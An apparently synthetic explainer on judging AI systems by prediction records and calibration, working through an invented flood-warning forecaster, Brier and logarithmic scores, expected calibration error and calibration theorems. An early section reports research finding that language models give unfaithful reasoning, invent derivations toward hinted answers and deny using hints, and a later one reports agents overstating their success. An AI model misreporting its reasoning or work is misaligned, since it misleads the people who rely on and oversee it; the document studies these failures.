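# Judging an AI System's Reliability from Its Prediction Record and Calibration

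## What it means to judge an AI system by its predictions

Judging an AI system by its predictions means comparing them with what happened and using the comparison to decide how far to rely on the next prediction. The comparison uses a prediction record, also called a track record, which is a dated list of the system's predictions. Each prediction is entered before anyone knows the outcome and later marked with what happened. Weather services and forecasting tournaments keep such records, and anyone who uses an AI system can keep one too. Judging a system this way doesn't require knowing how it works inside or whether it understands the events it predicts.

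How an AI system reaches its conclusions is hard to inspect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, contrast today's systems with older "expert systems", which reasoned by explicit rules that an engineer could read. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes its output from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can simply read a reason off those numbers. The model can write an explanation, and many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. But Pan and colleagues point out that these steps may misdescribe how the model reached its conclusion, even when the conclusion is right.

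*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes several ways a model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer. In some experiments, researchers reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, and the models often changed their answers and gave plausible justifications that didn't mention the reordering. In others, researchers included the correct answer in the question as a hint, and the models often made up a derivation that led to it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that denied seeing any hint even though they used it. However, studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. An explanation is therefore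 worth having, but a reader usually cannot tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

Someone must still decide whether to rely on the system, and without a record people tend to decide by habit. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when a run of satisfactory uses raises people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site, launched an ongoing test of AI forecasters, its research engineer Ben Wilson said that people need to understand "at what point it becomes something we can actually rely on".

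### Three kinds of prediction

The most familiar kind of prediction is the probability of an event in the outside world. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question, dated 12 December 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The answer, yes, became final on 14 March 2024, so a forecaster who answered in December could not look it up. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, also asks models for probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, with questions from prediction markets and public databases, according to the research group Epoch AI. A question counts as settled (forecasting sites say "resolved") once a rule stated beforehand has fixed the outcome. If nobody has written down what counts as a successful return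 from orbit, people will disagree about how to score a partial success, and the question will add nothing to the record.

A system can also attach a confidence to an answer, which is a prediction that the answer will turn out correct when somebody checks, even if the fact in question is decades old. *SciPredict* (2026), a test in which language models predict the results of scientific experiments, has them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. If the ratings are informative, answers rated 5 should be right more often than answers rated 2. A scale like this allows a check of order only, because a rating of 4, unlike a stated confidence of 80%, doesn't specify how often the answer should be right.

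The last kind of prediction is a system's forecast of its own success at a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) use "prospective confidence" to mean the probability a model gives, before taking any action, that it will complete a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates before, during and after the work. In one of their tests, a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Pro reviewed software repairs that another copy had finished. The reviewing copy gave the repairs an average 77% chance of being correct, but 22% of them were correct.

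Judging a model's stated chance of success requires a record of its results. On one task from Suvarna and colleagues, two models each gave themselves an 88% chance of success. The larger model, GLM-5.2, then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and the smaller, Qwen3.5-9B, in none. A reader who saw only the predictions would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other.

Predictions about outside events and predictions about a system's own abilities need separate records. A system that forecasts elections well may still misjudge whether it can repair a program, and its election record is not direct evidence of how well it judges its own abilities.

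### A flood-warning system and its record

Suppose that a town stands on a river. Every evening at six an AI system gives the probability that the river will flood on the following day, where "flood" means a reading of 4 metres or more at the gauge on the town bridge. The system is invented, and so is this row of its record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of prediction | 14 November 2025, 18:00 |
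| Model version | 2.3 |
| Question | Will the bridge gauge read 4.0 m or more at any time on 15 November? |
| Information available | Bridge gauge at 2.9 m and rising; 38 mm of rain in the past day; official forecast of 25 mm more overnight |
| Probability | 70% |
| Hypothesis | The ground upstream is saturated, so the rain will run straight into the river. The upstream gauge should rise by at least 1 m some six hours before the river peaks at the bridge. |
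| Alternative predictions | If no rain falls overnight: 15%. If operators divert water into the upstream storage basin at 20:00: 35%. |
| Outcome | Flood; peak of 4.2 m at 11:20. The operators did not use the basin. |
| Review note | Forecast right, hypothesis wrong. The upstream gauge rose by only 0.2 m. Most of the water came down a tributary that joins the river below that gauge. |

Everything up to and including the alternative predictions is recorded at six in the evening. The outcome and the review note are added after the day is over.

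Whether 70% was a bold figure depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all similar cases. If the river has reached 4 metres on about 3 days in every 100 over the past ten years, a 70% forecast for 15 November is bold because it puts the chance of a flood at more than twenty times the usual rate. The flood does not prove the figure right, since a forecast of 40% or 95% would have been just as compatible with it. The figure can be tested only over many forecasts, by checking the system's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the days to which the system gives a 70% chance of a flood, about 70% should bring one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. When an agent states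 80% confidence, it should succeed 80% of the time.

### Accuracy on a test and reliability in use

A system can be highly accurate on a fixed set of questions and still fail completely at its job. If floods occur on 3% of days, a system that answered "no flood" every evening would be right 97% of the time but would never warn anybody.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy from reliability, using definitions from an international technical specification. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to do what the task requires, without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. For a system with a prediction record, reliability means how often, and how closely, people can depend on its outputs in a stated class of cases.

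A claim that a system is reliable should state the class of cases it covers, because an average doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose two flood systems each miss ten floods in a decade. One misses floods at scattered dates, while the other misses every flood caused by melting snow and none caused by rain. Their accuracy may be identical, but a flood officer could rely on the second system in autumn and ignore it in April. Rabanser and colleagues criticize the usual tests of AI agents on the same grounds, because a success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on particular, predictable tasks from one that fails equally often at random. They scored 15 models on consistency, robustness and predictability as well as accuracy, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

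Pan and colleagues would accept a claim of reliability only if it came with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Defining failure for the flood system would mean deciding whether a false alarm counts and, if so, whether it counts as much as a missed flood. The conditions matter because a record comes from particular cases. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) warns that a model with good average performance may become unreliable under distribution shift, when people use it on cases that differ from those in its record. A new dam upstream would be enough to cause such a shift for the flood system.

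### Predicting well and knowing the causes

A barometer has a good record of predicting storms because its needle falls with the air pressure as a storm approaches. The needle has no effect on the weather, so a sailor would gain nothing by pushing it back up.

Like a barometer, an AI system can detect signs that accompany an event without representing what causes it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis. A predictive hypothesis forecasts an outcome not yet observed ("the river will flood tomorrow"). A causal hypothesis states the effect of an intervention ("diverting water upstream will lower the peak"). A mechanistic hypothesis identifies the things and processes that produce the effect, such as saturated soil and the run-off from it. Besides fitting the observations that suggested it, a proposed mechanism should lead to new ones and identify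 the conditions under which the regularity fails.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy, which *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises. The lowest level is prediction from observation, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. Data from a lower level do not in general determine the answers at a higher one, and can mislead. In the flood record, for example, floods may well be more common on days when the storage basin was open, because operators open it when heavy rain is on its way. A system that had learned only this association would give a higher flood probability when the basin was open. An officer who thought that opening the basin caused the increase would keep it shut when the town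 most needed it open.

Forecasters face the same difficulty with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a good conditional forecast may fall short of a causal one, for the reason shown in the basin example.

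How much a wrong explanation matters depends on the decision. On 14 November the system gave a useful warning but explained it wrongly. The error made no difference to an officer who only had to decide whether to alert the town. But an officer who trusted the explanation and diverted the upstream water to lower the risk to 35% would have drained the wrong channel while the tributary flooded the streets.

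### Five instruments

The row above contains the material for five instruments, each suited to a different question.

| Instrument | Question |
|---|---|
| Prediction record | What did the system predict, when, from what information, and what happened? |
| Calibration | Do events given 70% happen about 70% of the time? |
| Prior causal hypothesis | Did the event happen for the reason stated beforehand, and did the other expected signs appear? |
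| Counterfactual log | What did the system predict for other inputs or actions, and what would have happened had nobody acted on its prediction? |
| Error review | Why did a settled prediction go wrong, or right? |

None of these methods requires a view into the system's workings, though some need more than its final answers. They come from different fields. Weather forecasters did much of the early work on calibration and related scores. Writing down a hypothesis before seeing the result comes from experimental science, and researchers have begun to ask AI systems to do it. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an AI agent that holds several causal hypotheses at once and records a prediction from each before it runs an experiment. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) use a card with six slots, including one for an intermediate sign to look for and one for a result that would refute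 the claim. Their trials did not confirm that a forecaster given the matching explanation predicts the outcome more accurately. Counterfactual logs draw on the statistics of cause and effect. Engineering firms have long used error reviews, with fixed procedures for reporting a failure, analysing it and correcting its cause, and Pan and colleagues adapt these procedures to AI.

No published standard appears to combine the five. The closest are drafts from NIST, which are more general. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment to suit their own aims. The agency took comments on it until 6 October 2026. NIST's July 2025 *Outline* for a proposed standard on AI testing leaves specific methods to an appendix because they are so diverse and some are still immature. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark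 Evaluations*, NIST's 2026 request for comments on a narrower draft, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as "only beginning to emerge".

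## Calibration, resolution and scoring rules

One day's outcome cannot show whether 70% was the right figure, but a season of forecasts provides more evidence. Suppose the town compares three forecasters over 100 days of a wet winter. The river floods on 20 of those days, far more often than its usual 3 in 100. Forecaster A gives a 20% chance of a flood every day. B gives 60% on 20 of the days and 10% on the other 80. C gives 90% on those same 20 days and 0% on the rest.

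| Forecaster | Stated probability | Days | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| B | 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| C | 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| C | 0% | 80 | 8 | 10% |

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Write p for the stated probability, and let Y equal 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value of p that it uses,

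P(Y = 1 | p) = p.

The left side is the chance of a flood on the days when the forecaster states p. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the same condition with the forecast as a function f(X) of the forecaster's information X. The chance is conditioned only on the forecast, so a forecaster can satisfy the condition while ignoring most of what it could have known. Forecaster A, for example, is calibrated on this record, even though B's results show that the days were not all alike.

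A reliability diagram graphs this comparison. (The name comes from meteorology, where "reliability" in this context means calibration.) The diagram groups the days by stated probability and has one point per group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of days that brought a flood on the vertical axis. It also has a diagonal line, where a calibrated forecaster's points should lie, and a horizontal line at the base rate, here 20%. It helps to write the number of days beside each point.

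A's diagram has a single point, where the two lines cross. B has two points on the diagonal, at 10% and 60%. C also has two points. The one at 90% lies 30 percentage points below the diagonal, because floods came less often than C stated, and the one at 0% lies 10 percentage points above it. Points that are too low on the right and too high on the left indicate overconfidence. If every point lay below the diagonal, the forecaster would instead be overstating the risk.

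Chance alone will move points off the diagonal. If the true chance of a flood is 60% on each of 20 independent days, the number of floods will fall between 8 and 16 about 96% of the time, so the point could easily appear anywhere from 40% to 80%. Real floods cluster because one storm can keep the river high for days, which widens the range further. This allowance doesn't apply to C's forecasts of 0%, which a single flood is enough to refute.

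### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

To rank the forecasters, the town needs a single number for each. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²,

where N is the number of days and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Under forecaster A, each of the 20 flood days costs 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the 80 dry days costs 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 16, and the average is 0.16. The same sum gives 0.12 for B and 0.146 for C. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every day.

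Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for every category, both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained three times, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier worried that verification schemes tempted forecasters to work out what would score well instead of what the weather would do. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself" under the new scheme.

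Two lines of algebra bear him out. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is q but states p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q.

A score is a proper scoring rule if no other statement has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some plausible alternatives are not. If the town scored forecasts by the absolute difference between p and y, A would average 0.32, and a forecaster who said 0% every day would do better, averaging 0.20. Anyone who put the chance below one half would do best to say zero. Another alternative is to count correct yes-or-no calls, treating any forecast above 50% as a call of "flood". B and C are then both right on 84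 days out of 100, and a forecast of 60% scores the same as one of 90%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard treatment of the subject, class this kind of count as proper but not strictly proper.

The other common strictly proper score is the logarithmic score. It is −ln p if the flood comes and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, averaged over the days. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, with higher better; here the sign is reversed so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.) A gets 0.500 and B gets 0.395. C gave a 0% chance of flooding on eight days when the river flooded. Since −ln 0 is infinite, even one such day is enough to make C's score infinite.

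The two scores would still rank A and C in opposite orders if C had said 1% instead of 0%. C's logarithmic score would be 0.573, which is worse than A's, and its Brier score would be 0.144, which is better than A's. Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster does best on average under either one by reporting the probabilities it actually believes, but propriety doesn't determine how to rank two imperfect forecasters.

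The disagreement makes sense once the forecasts are used to make a decision. Suppose a day of flooding causes 1 unit of damage, and a day of sandbagging the riverside would prevent that damage at a cost of c units. The officer should then order the sandbags whenever the forecast is above c. If c is 0.05, A's constant 20% leads the officer to sandbag every day, which costs 5 units over the winter. C's forecasts lead to a total cost of 9 units, 1 for sandbagging on 20 days and 8 for eight unprotected floods. If c is 0.3, C's forecasts become the better guide. The officer never sandbags under A and the damage is 20 units, while the total under C is 14.

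A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, connects such decisions to the scores. For a given c, a forecast can lead to an avoidable loss, either wasted sandbags or damage that sandbags would have prevented at lower cost. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1 with equal weight, this loss is exactly half the Brier score. Using weights of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, which are very large when c is near 0 or 1, gives the logarithmic score. That score suits a town for which protection is cheap and an unforeseen flood would be ruinous. A town that knows its own c can also compare the forecasters at that value.

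Calibration, resolution and scoring rules apply to probabilities from any source. Weather services scored human experts' judgements long before computers produced forecasts, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that the same scores apply to a machine's output.

### Murphy's decomposition

B's score is better than C's although both sorted the days in the same way. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the sorting from the numbers attached to it:

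Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Let n be the number of days on which a forecaster states a given p, f the share of those days that flood, and b the base rate for all N days. Then, summing over the values of p that the forecaster uses,

calibration error = Σ (n/N)(p − f)²

resolution = Σ (n/N)(f − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

In the reliability diagram, calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared distance from the horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of days. Uncertainty depends only on the river, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every forecaster.

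B's calibration error is zero and its resolution is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04. C has the same resolution, because resolution depends only on the observed frequencies in each group. C's calibration error is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.026.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
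| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.146 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three sets of forecasts: the ones issued, the same ones after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it. Recalibrating C changes its 90% to 60% and its 0% to 10%, which turns C into B, and the constant forecast is A. C's calibration error is the amount by which recalibration lowers its Brier score, 0.146 − 0.12 = 0.026. Its resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts score lower than the constant one, 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. Siegert also credits Bröcker with a proof that every proper score, including the logarithmic one, can be decomposed in this way.

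A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every day the same forecast, so it can't help an officer who can staff the pumps on only 20 days choose which ones. C is badly calibrated but informative, and its fault is easier to repair because a conversion table is enough. No conversion table would improve A. Brier wrote in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities was not sufficient to show how useful forecasts were, and that the most useful ones were generally those near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery described the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

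The repair is a little less certain than the table suggests, because it is judged on the same 100 days that supplied its frequencies, and those frequencies partly reflect luck. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition computed from a sample overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. The town should build C's conversion table from one winter's data and test it on the next winter's.

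The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. In ordinary years, with floods on 3% of days, the uncertainty is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, and a forecaster that said 3% every evening would get that score. It would look four times as good as B, even though its forecasts would not distinguish one day from another. Analysts often correct for this with a skill score, which is the percentage improvement over a reference forecast. With A as the reference, B's skill is 25% and C's is about 9%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

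A skill score also overstates a forecaster's skill if the reference is too easy to beat. Siegert decomposed 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score related to the Brier score that applies to quantities instead of events. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-term average, but 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple rule based on the previous summer's temperature. A fair reference for the flood system would likewise account for the season and whether the river is already high.

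### Expected calibration error

AI researchers usually report calibration as a different number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, without squaring. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) traces it to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997. A and B both have an ECE of 0. C gets 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, so its forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average. When a language model attaches confidence to its answers, researchers apply the same formula, with "the answer is right" in place of "the river floods".

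C's calibration is easy to measure because C uses only two values. A system that forecasts 61.3% one evening and 58.9% the next may never give the same forecast twice, and the observed frequency for a value used once can only be 0% or 100%. Analysts therefore sort the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event occurred. According to *Beyond ECE* (2026), the usual choice is 15 bins of equal width.

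The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. If all of C's forecasts go into one bin, the average forecast is 18% and the observed frequency is 20%, so the ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.02. The overstatement on 20 days nearly cancels the understatement on the other 80. Chatterjee and Barber construct a forecaster whose every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, with the direction of the error alternating rapidly along the scale. They use squared gaps, as Murphy did, so the true error is 0.2² = 0.04. With 25 full cycles of the alternation, their bound implies that an analyst using 10 bins would find an error of at most 0.016. Binning also causes a smaller problem for Murphy's decomposition, because the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when forecasts vary within a bin.

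More bins would expose such errors, but they also leave fewer forecasts in each bin, so chance variation can look like miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber calculate this effect for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With K bins and n forecasts, the measured squared error averages about K/(6n), although the true value is zero. For 15 bins and 100 days, that comes to 0.025, almost exactly C's true error. An analyst who used the customary bins on one winter's forecasts could hardly tell C from a perfectly calibrated forecaster by this measure. With 10,000 forecasts, the spurious error would shrink to 0.00025.

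*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects the ECE measured for a language model. The experiment drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from a test set of 771 sentences for detecting gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, so the upward bias was modest relative to the ECE, which was large at both sizes. Variation between subsets was a greater problem, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at 50 sentences and 0.008 at 500. The figure of 0.008 is probably too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences share most of their sentences.

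These instabilities can change which system appears better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that the ranking of models by ordinary binned calibration error can reverse when the number of bins changes. A reported ECE therefore means little without the number of bins, the number of forecasts and an estimate of the ECE a calibrated forecaster would have got on the same sample.

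### Alternatives to binned error

Chatterjee and Barber restate a result showing that no formula can remove the problem altogether. If a system's forecasts can take any value within some interval, no method of estimating its calibration error is accurate for every possible pattern of outcomes, however long the record, because the error might alternate over intervals smaller than the gaps between forecasts. The result doesn't apply to a forecaster that uses only a few fixed values, because each value then builds up its own record. A town that can specify the system's output could ask for multiples of 10%, which would avoid most of the difficulty but lose a little precision.

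For other systems, researchers have proposed several replacements. The most modest keeps the bins but chooses their number based on the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next.

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, estimates calibration error without fixed bins. It sorts the forecasts by size, multiplies each one's error (outcome minus forecast) by that of its neighbour in the list, and averages the products. If the forecaster is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If forecasts near 90% are all about 30 points too high, neighbouring errors tend to share a sign, and their product averages about 0.09. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close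 to it unless the error fluctuates wildly. In tests on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was closer than binning to the best available estimate of the error.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, return to recalibration. They fit a conversion rule to one part of the record, apply it to the rest, and use the improvement in score as their estimate of the calibration error. Because the rule is tested on outcomes it was not fitted to, the estimate is on average no higher than the true error, but it can be much too low if the rule is poor. On yes-or-no tasks built so that the true error was known, the method was among the most accurate of the 17 compared.

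Hartline and colleagues also object that calibration measures can penalise honest forecasts. Suppose that the true chance of an event varies from day to day between one third and two thirds, and that an honest forecaster states it exactly. No prediction repeats, so the forecaster's ECE, measured without bins, is at least one third. A forecaster that says 50% every day gets an error close to zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known until then, replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never makes the measured error worse and often improves it. Choosing or training a system by such a measure would therefore favour forecasts like those of forecaster A. Other theorems show that a forecaster can pass some calibration tests with no knowledge of the events.

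Their own measure gives an honest forecaster no reason to change its figures. It splits the forecasts in two at a cut-off between 0 and 1, adds up the errors on each side, and sums the squares of the two totals. It then divides by the square of the number of forecasts and averages over all possible cut-offs. On the flood record, A and B get 0 and C gets 0.009. A's zero shows that even a truthful measure of calibration does not measure resolution, so the town still needs the Brier or logarithmic score for that.

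### Calibration within subgroups

B has no calibration error and the best score of the three, but it could still have errors that these measures miss. Suppose that of the 20 days on which B forecast 60%, ten had heavy rain and ten had melting snow. The river flooded on nine of the rain days and three of the snow days, which makes 12 floods in 20 days, or exactly 60%. But the forecast should have been 90% for the rain days and 30% for the snow days. Neither the reliability diagram nor any of the measures above would reveal these opposite errors, because they all group days by the forecast alone, and within that group the errors cancel.

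The remedy is to require calibration in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | p, G) = p

for every group G on a list. Berta and colleagues mention this stronger requirement, called multicalibration, and credit it to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. The groups may overlap, so that one day can count under "snow", "weekend" and "reservoir full" at once. The same condition applies when the groups are people. A medical system could be calibrated over all patients while overstating the risk for women and understating it for men.

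Correcting the forecasts group by group also improves the overall score. If a forecast is wrong by an average of d on a share w of all days, shifting it by d on those days lowers the Brier score by w × d². Each of B's two groups makes up a tenth of the winter and is off by 0.3, so each correction lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, and the two together lower it from 0.12 to 0.102. In Murphy's terms, all of the gain is in resolution, since B's overall calibration error was already zero. A program can repeat the correction over a long list of overlapping groups and be sure to finish, because every shift larger than a chosen tolerance lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot go below zero.

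This check is also limited by the amount of data. If the true chance of a flood on B's snow days were 60%, there would still be three or fewer floods in ten such days about 5% of the time. An analyst who checked 20 groups of that size would expect about one such shortfall even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. It is therefore better to choose the groups before looking at the outcomes, and to pick ones where there is a reason to expect a difference, as with rain and snow.

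## How a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowledge

Forecaster A, which gave a 20% chance of a flood every day, was perfectly calibrated over the wet winter although it couldn't tell which days were more likely to flood. It did have the right base rate, but a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run, on any series of outcomes, without knowing the base rate.

### Dawid's theorem and Oakes's counterexample

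*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster that gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets at its odds into a certain loss. It is also Bayesian, meaning that it starts with one set of probabilities for everything that might happen and updates them as outcomes arrive. An examiner picks some of the days, choosing each one before its outcome is known, and compares the average forecast on those days with the share on which it rained. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that the gap between these two numbers will shrink to zero as the chosen days accumulate. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error (outcome minus forecast) has an average of zero given everything it knew the evening before, and such errors average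 out to zero in the long run.

The theorem describes a coherent forecaster's belief about its own calibration, and that belief may be false. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, pointed out that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on even-numbered days is also coherent. Dawid found the result troubling because a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility that it is miscalibrated, however bad its record becomes. He thought this was harmless in a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people would modify or discard the program once its predictions clearly conflicted with reality.

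Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but he left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could be, by making the chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two never agree. In a simpler version without chance, a river floods whenever the forecast probability of a flood is below 50% and stays low otherwise. No deterministic rule, meaning one that computes each forecast from the past without randomness, can be calibrated on the resulting sequence.

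One such rule, which Dawid also discusses, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r floods in n days:

| Day | Floods so far | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 in 0 days | 50% | No flood |
| 2 | 0 in 1 | 33% | Flood |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 50% | No flood |
| 4 | 1 in 3 | 40% | Flood |
| 5 | 2 in 4 | 50% | No flood |
| 6 | 2 in 5 | 43% | Flood |

The river never floods on a 50% day and always floods on the others, so every forecast is at least 50 percentage points off. A rule that used this alternation to make its forecasts would also fail, because its different forecasts would produce a different sequence of floods. But the failure depends on treating 49% and 50% as separate forecasts. Over time, all the forecasts in the table approach 50%, and the river floods on half of the days, so an analyst who put the forecasts in one bin would find almost no error. *Faster online calibration without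 randomization* (2022) notes that deterministic rules can satisfy "weak" or "smooth" versions of calibration, which treat nearby forecasts almost alike.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run. It can do this on every sequence of outcomes while knowing nothing about what generates them. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

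Hart's 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. Each evening the forecaster picks a probability of flooding from a short list (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), and an opponent decides whether the river floods. Neither knows the other's choice for that day, but both remember all earlier choices. The forecaster aims for a low expected calibration error, computed with one bin for each listed probability.

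1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any dice the opponent rolls. It then knows each day's chance of a flood and can state that chance to the nearest 10%. Rounding costs at most 5 percentage points. Over enough days, luck adds no more than another 5 on average, so the expected error is at most 10 points.
2. Every strategy of the opponent therefore has some reply that limits the error to 10 points, though different strategies may need different replies.
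3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that, in a finite game where both players may randomize, a single strategy can do the work of all those replies. In matching pennies, for instance, two players each show heads or tails and the first wins if the coins match. If she knew her opponent's habits, she could win at least half the time. She can also win half the time against anyone, knowing nothing, by tossing her coin.
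4. In the forecasting game, therefore, one randomized strategy keeps the expected error to 10 points against every opponent.

This proof doesn't reveal what the strategy is, but other proofs do. One approach, due to Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, is to randomize between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose that the river has flooded on 26 of the 50 days when the forecaster said 40%, which is 6 more than the 20 floods those forecasts implied. It has flooded on 17 of the 40 days when the forecaster said 50%, which is 3 fewer than implied. Tonight the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the value with the larger gap gets the smaller chance. The sum of the squared gaps is now 6² + 3² = 45, and it will change as follows:

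| Forecast | If the river floods | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +7.56 | −4.64 |
| 50% | −2.75 | +3.25 |
| Average over the random choice | +0.69 | +0.62 |

The opponent could make either forecast's record much worse if it knew which one was coming, but it gains very little by either choice against the mixture. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair, because floods can't be less frequent than a forecast of 0% or more frequent than one of 100%, so somewhere along the list a value with too many floods is followed by one with too few. If some value has no gap, the forecaster states that value instead. Repeating the procedure every evening keeps the average gap to roughly the spacing of the list. The calculation uses only past forecasts and outcomes, with no information about rain, soil or the upstream gauge.

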